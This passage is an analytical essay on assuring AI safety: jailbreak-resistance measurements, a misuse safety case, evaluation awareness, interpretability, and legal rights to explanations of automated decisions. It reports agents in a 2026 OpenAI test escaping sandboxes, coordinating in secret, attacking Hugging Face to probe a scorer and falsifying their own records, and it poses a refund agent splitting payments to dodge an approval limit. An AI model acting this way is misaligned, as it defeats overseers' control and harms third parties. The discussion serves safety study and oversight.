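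Good tests account for attackers who retry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts, half of them generated by an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In the other, attacking programs change their approach in response to Astra's answers, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI ran both without the classifiers that protect the released product, so the results cover only one layer of the system. For prompt injection, the card instead reports that Astra resisted hidden instructions 99.79% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries.

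Another approach is to measure how much work an attacker needs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort required varied widely. An expert using a publicly known jailbreak needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer biological misuse requests. For a model released six months later, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours.

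AISI found that safeguards had improved much less outside biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their defences. A classifier trained to recognise one kind of harm may not detect any other. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them, and more capable models did not resist attacks noticeably better.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one for every domain they tested. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI points out that if one model refuses an attacker,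 the attacker will probably try another, so the weakest available model matters most.

These figures can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and expects people to eventually find universal ones for Fable 5. If complete resistance isn't possible, the question is how much resistance is enough.

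### From an attacker's effort to expected harm

Seven hours of expert work may be plenty of protection against a bored teenager and very little against someone planning an attack for months. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn such a measurement into an estimate of harm. Their imaginary developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than some chosen amount of expected harm per year. It proceeds as follows:

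1. Specialists write a set of requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers to them from the protected model. The developer records how long each member needs to obtain each number of answers. To allow for account bans, it measures separately how long a banned user needs to get a new account, and adds that time.
3. Specialists estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does.
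4. The developer adds the time from step 2 to the time an attacker would need with an unprotected model. Some attackers will now give up before they succeed.
5. It calculates the expected harm with the protected assistant and subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant did not exist. The difference is the "uplift".

The expected harm per year is *a* × *D* × *s*, where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a success, and *s* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The safeguards work by lowering *s*.

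As an invented example, suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt, each success does $1 billion of damage, and anyone who persists to the end has a 2% chance of success. The work takes 60 days with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add another 90 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1% | $4 million |
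| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 50% | $200 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 5% | $20 million |

The protected assistant adds $16 million a year, compared with $196 million for the unprotected one. If the developer had set its limit at $25 million, it could release the protected assistant.

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans, so one month was enough time to respond.

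### The weakest premises

The calculation depends most on numbers that nobody can measure well. In the invented example, if 15% of attackers would persist for 150 days instead of 5%, the expected harm triples to $60 million and the assistant fails. The red team measures how long an attack takes, so it can't show how long real attackers would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious versions of them. However, people will ignore a model that is so cautious it keeps predicting disasters.

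The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, because a published jailbreak may cut the 90 days to an afternoon for every attacker at once. The simulation allows for a sudden failure like this but assumes that it doesn't attract more attackers, although news that a well-known safeguard had failed might well attract them.

The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, and requires a red team more skilled than them. Starting with novices is sensible because they have the most to gain from an assistant's help. But the developer needs separate evidence that experts gain little, and Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for this. The outside experts who defeated Anthropic's two-stage classifiers show that even a well-paid red team may not include the most capable attackers.

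The one-month response to jailbreaks is the premise most likely to fail for computer attacks. It works for harms that take an attacker weeks of questions and practical work. If a few answers can do serious damage within days, the developer will learn of the jailbreak too late. Clymer and colleagues leave these faster harms as an open problem, so their argument does not automatically apply to a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

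Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A developer cannot take this for granted if the model might work against its own safeguards.

The safety case is still more useful than a claim that a model has "strong safeguards", because a critic can identify the number she disputes and check whether changing it would change the decision. It also shows that a safeguard can be good enough for one harm but not for another, even with the same miss rate.

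### When the weights are public

All of this applies only when users reach the model through a service the developer controls. A developer can instead publish the model's weights (its parameters), so that anyone can run a copy on their own computers. AISI says that people can then cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. The developer can't ban people from using copies they already have, or fix weaknesses in those copies.

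Once a model is published, the added time in the safety case falls to almost nothing and the one-month response is no longer possible, so the developer needs a different argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes a safety case based on safeguards from an "inability" case, in which the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. Only an inability case can still hold after publication, and only if nobody can add the missing ability later. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective for models that work with proteins, but might not last if someone trained the published model further.

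A developer could also argue that publication makes society better able to defend itself, for example by helping people find and repair software flaws. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument but leave it out of their example. The argument requires evidence about the whole world's defences, which a developer can't get by testing its own model.

Public model weights also affect the safety cases of developers who keep their weights private. Suppose a published model already lets attackers in the invented example finish in 60 days. The harm without the developer's assistant is then $200 million, so an equally capable assistant adds no harm even if it has no safeguards. Every developer could truthfully say that its product made little difference while the total risk stayed high. A regulator who wants to limit total risk therefore cannot rely on uplift alone.

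Safeguards on the most capable private models can still delay misuse until defenders have prepared for it. This delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", may be short. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading private models released four to seven months earlier.

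## Models that may work against their safeguards, and what looking inside can show

The safety case for misuse depended on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The designs borrowed from aircraft and reactors depend on the assumption that the opaque component may fail but won't look for ways around the component that restrains it. Neither assumption is safe to make about a capable agent whose safeguards obstruct its goal.

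### When a safeguard is in the way

An agent can work against its safeguards without being malicious or wanting anything in the way a person does. Suppose the developer trained the refund agent to close complaints quickly, and the shop requires an employee to approve refunds above $200. The agent might send a $300 refund as two payments of $150, because that closes the complaint sooner. It would be exploiting a gap in the rule, not misreading something, and it may do so again whenever the rule slows it down.

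This makes the usual estimate of residual risk unreliable. Suppose the payment system wrongly approves 1 kind of request in 10,000. An agent that makes 1,000 random errors a day would make that kind of request about once every ten days. An agent that tries one kind after another will find it within 10,000 attempts, and 1,000 copies that share their results need at most ten attempts each. All the copies can then use it every time. A person attacking the system from outside could search in the same way, but the agent already has permissions inside it.

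Littlewood and Rushby's bound holds up better, because it already assumes that an imperfect limit fails whenever the agent does. But it also assumes that a perfect limit stays perfect. If the agent can change the payment system's code or obtain an administrator's password, it can make a perfect limit useless. The shop therefore has to show both that the limit is correct and that the agent cannot tamper with it. Ruling out tampering is much harder than checking a comparison of two numbers, because it involves all the software the agent can reach.

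The list of possible harms also grows with the agent's abilities. Once the developer installs a model that can find programming flaws, the shop has to consider what the agent would do with a flaw in the order database, even though nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A clean record in 3,000 test conversations is reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way with real customers. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and usually measure it by AUC (area under the curve). The model scores how likely each transcript is to come from a test. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

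Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The best result on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. The two sets of transcripts differ, so these results don't show that models have almost caught up with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 on the new set.

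The results also depend on details that have little to do with recognising a test. Every model in one comparison rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A model may also react to the style of a test more than to its purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varies style and purpose separately across 5,733 prompts, with benchmark-like and casual wording in both tests and ordinary use. If models recognise tests by their style, testers can at least change the wording.

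An agent that recognizes tests only imperfectly could still do a lot of damage. It might misbehave only when a conversation looks sufficiently real. If its scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.89 it could misbehave in 1 test out of 1,000 and in about 1 real conversation out of 11. The shop's 3,000 clean tests, which seemed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, would then be compatible with a rate almost 90 times higher in use.

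Nobody has shown that a model does this, and the AUC is an unreliable basis for the calculation. Li and colleagues calculated each score from at most five yes-or-no answers, so the scores are too coarse to show how well a model recognises the most obviously real conversations. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

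There is some evidence that models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding by the research group Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs that involved scheming. Anthropic reported that remarks about being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

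A model that recognizes it is being tested can look worse than it is, as well as better. It may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. In the most serious incident so far, the agents knew they were in a test, but their actions had real consequences.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. During the tests, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give another account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control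 them. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and their task did not include checking the company's own report.

OpenAI had relied on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had tested this setup, but the sandbox depended on a shared internal service with flaws that nobody knew about. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and pooled what they learned. About 700 of them joined the attack.

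OpenAI wrongly assumed that isolation would hold by itself. It had other safeguards that it was not using in these tests. One was software that reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, and alerts staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public chatbot could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests.

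These figures support using several layers, but OpenAI produced them after the event, and during the investigation it had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen yet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one team there noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team responded to what looked like an ordinary security problem by rebuilding the affected service, then let the tests resume.

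The agents' reasons would have been hard to predict. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Stuck agents looked for a way to cheat. Many believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

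OpenAI had clearly foreseen that an agent might try to escape, since it built a sandbox to contain it. But a hazard analyst would have been very unlikely to list the possibility that the agent would attack another company to look for clues about a check that did not exist. Like the shop's payment limit, the sandbox was meant to work whatever caused the agent to try to escape, but it had openings that nobody had listed.

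The incident also weakens another kind of outside evidence, the records of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. Falsified records can still mislead an auditor, so the shop should keep its logs where the agent cannot change them.

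### What changed afterwards

OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted internet access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, uses tools in training or evaluation. It also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

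On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model gained limited, unauthorised access to the internet. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused this work for 11 days and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

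Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and it fixed the further flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

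By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, in light of the July incident, isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

None of this required understanding the models' internal computation. The July incident is therefore better evidence for using several safeguards together than for interpretability. However, the monitoring relies heavily on what agents write about their intentions, and that text may not match the computation behind it. In July, agents that planned to falsify their actions did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning. If a future model also concealed its reasoning, the monitor would have to rely on the model's actions alone.

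### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would hide its deception. He compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be of some use but should not be relied on.

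Suppose one model always follows its instructions, and another does so only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, both produce the same test results. By Bayes' rule, if the shop thought the odds were 20 to 1 that it had the first model, they are still 20 to 1 after 3,000 clean tests. To change those odds, the shop needs evidence about something that differs between the models, such as their internal computation or their behaviour in real use. But bad behaviour in real use may cause harm before the shop sees it.

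Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks. He describes an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find, and the experiment does not show that they needed to look inside the model to find it.

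Interpretability still has far to go. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million about 3% at most. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates, reliable diagnosis may come too late for the first such systems.

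### The case against reverse-engineering

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which parts of a model perform which steps. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against this approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that researchers should not expect to understand a large model neuron by neuron, just as weather forecasters do not trace every molecule in the air. A model may take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost all of it, including unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

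They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, hardly changed when researchers replaced the values in some of the model's layers with random ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the components of a large model that seemed to perform one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind announced it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading method for finding features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

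The argument about compression is strong against the hope of understanding everything a model does, but weaker against the aim of detecting one property, since a doctor can find a broken bone without a complete account of the body. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept something close to this. They favour representation engineering, which also looks inside the model, searching for patterns of activity across many neurons that it can strengthen or suppress. They disagree with Amodei about how much detail is useful, though his scan might not need every neuron either.

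Neel Nanda leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post written in a personal capacity, he doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe, "with interpretability or otherwise". He still wants people to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence. He objects to treating it as the only route to reliability just because outside tests have flaws, since interpretability has flaws too.

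This is the most convincing of the three positions, though it leaves open how much the extra layer adds. That depends on how often the second check misses the same cases as the first. Measuring this overlap properly requires a collection of models known to be deceptive, and so far researchers have had to make most of their examples themselves.

### When a model has information and does not use it

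Accurate evidence from inside a model may not be enough to correct it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave it 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. By their count, the model detected 65 of those hazardous cases, or 45%, in its answers. They then trained a linear probe, the kind of simple formula that Anthropic uses in its classifiers, on the model's internal numbers. The probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98.

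Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because they subtracted the share of hazards detected from an AUC, which measures something different. Their software also missed some answers that recommended urgent action. A better reading of the answers shows that the model detected 73% of the hazards, which cuts the gap to about 25 points.

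The mixture of cases may also have raised the probe's score. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained hazards. The other 200 came from real patient messages, and only 12 of them contained hazards. A probe that learned only to distinguish the doctors' cases from the real ones would have an AUC of about 0.83. The model's internal numbers may well contain useful information about hazards, but the pooled AUC of 0.98 does not show how well the probe would work in a clinic.

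The more important result came when the researchers tried to use internal information to correct the errors. They tested four approaches, one of them on a second model, Steerling-8B. The table shows the strongest results they highlight for each approach.

| Approach | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
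| Amplify hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift internal activity at one layer toward that of correct cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steer along a direction that separates correct cases from missed ones | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling-8B, suppressing randomly chosen concepts worked about as well as suppressing the relevant ones. The last two approaches helped only at high strength, and at a standard setting each lost as many correct detections as it gained. The researchers had found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying features changed nothing. Anthropic had more success with its Golden Gate Bridge feature, but researchers cannot assume that a feature they can read will also let them control the model.

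The study covers two small models and one task, so it does not show that such corrections must fail in larger models. It also tested only changes made while a model was running, and retraining might work better. Basu and colleagues suggest that the probe is more promising as an independent monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. The shop could use internal evidence in the same way, without repairing the model.

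But such a probe can only help with harms that people have identified and understood in advance. Basu and colleagues needed doctors to label the 400 cases before they could train their probe. A probe for deception would also need examples of deception, and one trained on artificial examples might miss real deception.

### What internal evidence can do now

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, accept much of the criticism of their field. They want researchers to judge their work by the decisions it makes possible and to compare it with simpler methods. On one benchmark, prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods. But they also describe successes, including a project in which researchers traced which demonstrations had harmed a robot's training and got leading results with a third of the original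 data.

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability is indispensable for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They argue that alignment depends on what a model is trying to achieve, so behavioural tests cannot fully establish it. Even if they are right, interpretability may not be able to establish it either. They call verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence that the model has one, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it has none if researchers have identified only a small part of what is in the model.

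Some developers already use evidence from inside the model to check their tests. Researchers can find a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test, weaken or strengthen it, and run the test again. If the model's behaviour changes, the original result depended partly on whether the model recognised it as a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported such effects on safety-related behaviour in the system cards (published safety reports) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

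This is a good use of partial understanding, because evaluators can learn that a test result is unreliable without explaining the whole model. But the method cannot show that the adjusted test is reliable, because the model may have other ways to recognise a test, and changing one pattern may affect more than recognition. The method also requires access to the model's internals. A shop that rents its model does not have that access, so it would have to rely on the developer's report or on an outside evaluator who does.

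### When neither is enough

Safeguards may be insufficient for capable agents, but that does not yet mean interpretability is needed, though people who worry about such agents often assume it does. The measures OpenAI added after July all relied on evidence from outside the model, and such measures may be enough for an agent with few permissions. The refund agent does not need internet access or the ability to run programs, so the shop can withhold both.

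Interpretability becomes necessary when no outside measure would reveal or contain a harm in time. The clearest case is a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test and can do irreversible damage the first time it misbehaves. But the evidence does not show that today's interpretability methods are reliable enough for a developer to rule out deception with them.

If safeguards are not enough without understanding the model, and the available interpretability methods cannot provide that understanding, a developer can still narrow the model's use, delay it or accept the risk. OpenAI has done some of each. It now trains its models on stored web pages instead of giving them live internet access, which limits what they can do. It also paused training, which it said significantly set back its research. When it resumed in October, it judged its protections sufficient but acknowledged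 that future models might find other gaps.

An organisation can more easily justify accepting a risk when it would suffer the harm itself. The shop, for example, can choose to accept some losses from mistaken refunds. But Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's July tests. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

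## Decisions that owe a person reasons

A bank chooses the model that decides on its loans, but many of the model's mistakes harm the applicants. Suppose the model refuses 3 of every 100 people who would have repaid, whereas the bank's loan officers refused 5. The bank has a good case for switching, but an applicant who is refused cannot tell from those figures whether she is one of the 3. The bank's safeguards also do little for her. A cap on the size of each loan, for example, limits the bank's losses but doesn't help her if a mistaken refusal stops her from buying a house.

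Whatever the error rate, she can reasonably ask the bank for several things:

- the grounds, meaning what the decision actually rested on
- a way to correct errors in the information about her
- a way to change the outcome next time
- proof of equal treatment, meaning evidence that the bank treats similar applicants alike whatever their race or sex

Correcting errors takes the least knowledge of the model. If the bank shows the applicant the figures it used, she may notice that the £8,000 listed as her debt includes a £6,000 loan she repaid last year. An employee can then correct the figure and run the model again. Neither of them has to know how the model works, but the list of figures has to be short enough to check.

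Proving equal treatment requires comparing many decisions, as in the shop's comparison of refunds for customers who write in fluent and broken English. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that large statistical analyses are likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. It cites an experiment in which models that relied mainly on inputs people considered fair became less accurate and slightly more racially biased. A list of harmless-looking inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

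### Counterfactual explanations

Methods for explaining an opaque model's decisions are best developed for telling people how to change the outcome. Wachter and colleagues propose that organisations give counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed a decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. The explanation gives the values of certain inputs, and other values that would have produced a different result if everything else had stayed the same.

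Suppose this applicant also owes £8,000. The bank's software runs the model repeatedly with different figures and finds three changes that would get her the loan:

| Change | Calculation | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 15,000 / 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Debts fall to £2,000 | 6,000 / 3,000 | 2.0 |
| Income rises to £37,500 and debts fall to £5,000 | 7,500 / 10,000 + 3,000 / 3,000 | 1.75 |

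To compare a change in income with a change in debt, the software divides each by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much that figure varies among applicants. An MAD of £10,000 for income means that half of all applicants earn within £10,000 of the median. In symbols, the distance between the real applicant *x* and the altered applicant *x*′ is the sum, over all inputs *k*, of

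|*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

The software then looks for the *x*′ that makes the following total as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered applicant, *y*′ is the score she needs, and *d* is the distance. The software raises the weight λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to *y*′. This distance measure tends to leave most inputs unchanged, so the explanations are short.

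By this measure the rise in income is the smallest change, but the applicant may find it easier to pay off £6,000 of debt than to earn another £15,000 a year. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals. The applicant can also use each one to see which figures to check. If the letter mentions her debts, for example, she can check whether they wrongly include the loan she repaid.

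The researchers tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their college grades, entrance exam scores and race. Even this network had 941 weights, too many for a person to follow. Their first measure of distance ignored how much each input normally varies, and one of the resulting counterfactuals contained a negative grade average. When they scaled each input by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the results made sense. One student would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 34. For the two Black students in their table, the counterfactuals changed their exam scores and changed their race to white. The researchers could see that the network's predictions depended on race without tracing its weights.

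The same network produced the predictions for the white students, but their counterfactuals left race unchanged. An applicant whose letter does not mention race therefore cannot conclude that race made no difference.

Counterfactuals have other limits. A counterfactual may involve something the applicant cannot change, such as her age. The method also treats inputs as independent. If she changes jobs to earn £45,000, she loses her years of service with her old employer, and the model may reject her application for that. Wachter and colleagues accept this weakness because an accurate account of how inputs affect one another would be very hard to build and explain. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies, though it could promise to honour the letter for, say, a year.

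The method works best on tables of meaningful numbers. Researchers can often change an image model's answer by altering pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and an explanation made of such changes would be useless. Models that read job applications written in prose may have a similar problem.

### Explanations that mislead

A counterfactual shows the applicant what would have led to a favourable decision, but it doesn't give the full reasons for the actual one. Many organisations try to supply those reasons with a second, simpler program that imitates the opaque model. Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that the resulting explanations can mislead the people who rely on them.

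In one hypothetical example, a law school decides whom to admit from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. On invented data for 150 applicants, a simple formula makes 9 mistakes and a small neural network makes 6. The school can easily explain the formula by publishing it. To explain the network, the school draws a straight line that roughly follows the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line is accurate for typical applicants but not for unusual ones. According to the line, a rejected applicant with an LSAT score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. If she raises her average to 3.2 and reapplies, the school will reject her again.

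LIME, a widely used program, fits a new line for each applicant, which should reduce this error. Babic and Cohen reply that this makes matters worse, because applicants then receive different formulas and none of them is the rule the school applied. They are right that such an explanation does not give the actual reasons for the decision. But a rejected applicant may mainly want to know what would have got her admitted, and she could learn that from an approximation that is accurate for cases like hers.

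A counterfactual avoids part of this criticism. If the bank ran the real model with an income of £45,000 and the model approved the loan, the letter is true. But all three counterfactuals in the loan example are true, and the bank chooses which ones to mention. If a different postcode would also have got the applicant the loan, the bank could mention her income and leave out the postcode. An auditor could prevent this by setting the search method in advance.

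Much like Rudin, Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, but they acknowledge that these are sometimes less accurate and want organisations to be open about that trade-off. Their example shows that it matters whom the errors affect. The formula wrongly admits eight applicants and wrongly rejects one, while the network wrongly admits four and wrongly rejects two. The network is therefore better for the school, but the formula is slightly better for applicants who deserve a place. Real admissions data might look quite different.

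### Credit notices in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before modern AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered, and saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

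This rule requires the lender to give the grounds for its decision, so it is harder to satisfy with an opaque model than a duty to show people their data. The lender has to know which factors counted most, though it need not explain the model's arithmetic. An approximation of the kind Babic and Cohen criticise may identify the wrong factors.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said that lenders could not base credit decisions on complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) shows that, at the same time, the CFPB withdrew a later circular on the sample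 forms that lenders use to give these reasons.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. The CFPB (2025) said that it now generally avoids issuing guidance and would consider reinstating some of the withdrawn documents, whose content it did not dispute. But lenders no longer have a clear statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and a lender with an opaque model may now be more willing to test whether it does. Regulation B also covers only credit, so it does not help job applicants.

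### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a wider range of decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally demand human review, give their point of view and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

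Wachter and colleagues argued that none of this created a binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding, and they thought a general overview of the system would satisfy the other provisions.

The EU's Court of Justice has since read the law more generously. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but stating how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual, so a company may be able to comply without understanding the model's internals.

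Article 22 leaves a gap when an employee makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person takes part. Anyone seriously affected by the decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". That wording concerns the decision and the procedure, and does not obviously require an explanation of how the model computed its output.

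As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as employment and access to essential services, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. An applicant could answer that the Act already lists these uses and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted it delayed. It is unclear which reading a court would accept.

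### State v. Loomis

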